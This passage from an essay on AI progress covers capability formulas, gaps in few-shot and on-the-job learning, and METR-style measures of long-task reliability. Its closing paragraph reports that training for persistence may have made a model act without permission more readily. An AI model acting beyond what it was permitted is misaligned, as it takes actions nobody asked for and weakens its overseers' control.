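A model scores 50 per cent on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty, and the parameter *a* determines how sharply the score rises from there. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so the formula gives them 83 and 93 per cent on a test with a difficulty of 0 and an *a* of 1. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the gains from better methods was somewhat higher than earlier estimates.

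The best score on an index that Epoch AI built with this method rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. That roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models, though the first one came five months later. If reasoning caused the change, a single idea nearly doubled the pace of improvement. But an index that gives each model one number can't show that all models lack an ability unless someone has written a test for it.

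### Three things people still do better

The gaps that critics mention most often are in learning on the job, learning from few examples, and working reliably for a long time. The four questions that helped clarify the cases of chess and the atomic bomb have different answers for each gap.

| Test | Learning on the job | Learning from few examples | Reliability over long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
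| Unlimited computation | Passes only if the machine can learn from few examples | Passes on paper, with a formula like Hutter's | Passes where a program can check the result |
| Planning | Companies can cost the training for one job, but not a machine that learns any job | Nobody can say what it would cost | Long tasks have become steadily more manageable as spending rose |
| Repetition | Nobody has a full success to repeat | The same | Rival companies match each other within months |
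| Surprise | New training can damage old skills | Models fail at things close to what they have mastered | Many ordinary mistakes, and a few faults that nobody can explain |

Of the gaps in today's systems, learning from few examples looks most like one that needs a new idea. If a child hears 50 million words, Chinchilla, a fairly small model by today's standards, was trained on about 28,000 times as much text. Sutskever notes that people learn mathematics and programming well, even though these are too recent for evolution to have given them a head start, as it may have done for seeing and moving. He takes this as a sign that people have a better way to learn.

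He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), Patel doubts that training methods have become much better at making use of little data in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly supplied more and better data.

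A trained model, however, can learn quickly. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives only a few examples of its rule, and Astra usually finds it. Slow training can therefore produce a fast learner, at least for problems that fit into its context. Hutter's formula also describes how an ideal learner would use very little data, although choosing its starting assumptions remains difficult. Researchers therefore have something like a specification but lack a design theory that would let a real computer approach it.

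The gap in learning on the job depends partly on the gap in learning from little data. A company normally fixes a model's weights before releasing it, so what the model learns at work has to go into notes. With unlimited computing power, the company could retrain the model every night on that day's events, but a model that needs many examples would learn almost nothing from one employee's day. Retraining on new material can also make a network lose skills it had before, a problem that psychologists described in 1989 and that developers can reduce but haven't solved.

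Companies work around this by teaching skills in advance. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes an industry that builds practice environments for tasks such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He asks why anyone would build these if a machine that learns like a person were close. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that this need for data would slow progress but not stop it.

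Both could be right, because they have different goals in mind. If human-level AI means a machine that can do every job that exists today, a company could in principle work through the list, limited by engineering. But the list never ends if the machine must be able to take up a new job as a person does. Sutskever prefers this second goal. He points out that no person knows how to do every job, and he wants a machine like a very able fifteen-year-old who is eager to learn one.

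Reliability over long tasks is the gap that looks most like an engineering problem. METR, which tests AI agents, measures a task's length by the hours a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about one hour for a leading model in early 2025 and at least 16 hours for one in spring 2026, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Ho and colleagues found that it rises regularly with their measure of capability, so that a typical year's improvement in capability multiplies it by 7.6.

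Success half the time is far from what an employer would call reliable. If a mistake is equally likely at every moment, a model with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a 16-hour task has a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of

16 hours × (ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5) = 0.23 hours

or 14 minutes. To reach 99 per cent at 16 hours, it would have to make mistakes 69 times less often. That is about six doublings, or two years if METR's measure continues to double every four months. OpenAI's own figures point the same way: more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours that its agents carried out in 2026 had still needed some human intervention. Models that notice and correct their mistakes could improve faster than this calculation suggests.

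Some failures are systematic, though. If training for persistence made GPT-6.1 Astra more willing to act without permission, more of the same training would let a model work longer but also give it more opportunities to do something nobody asked for.
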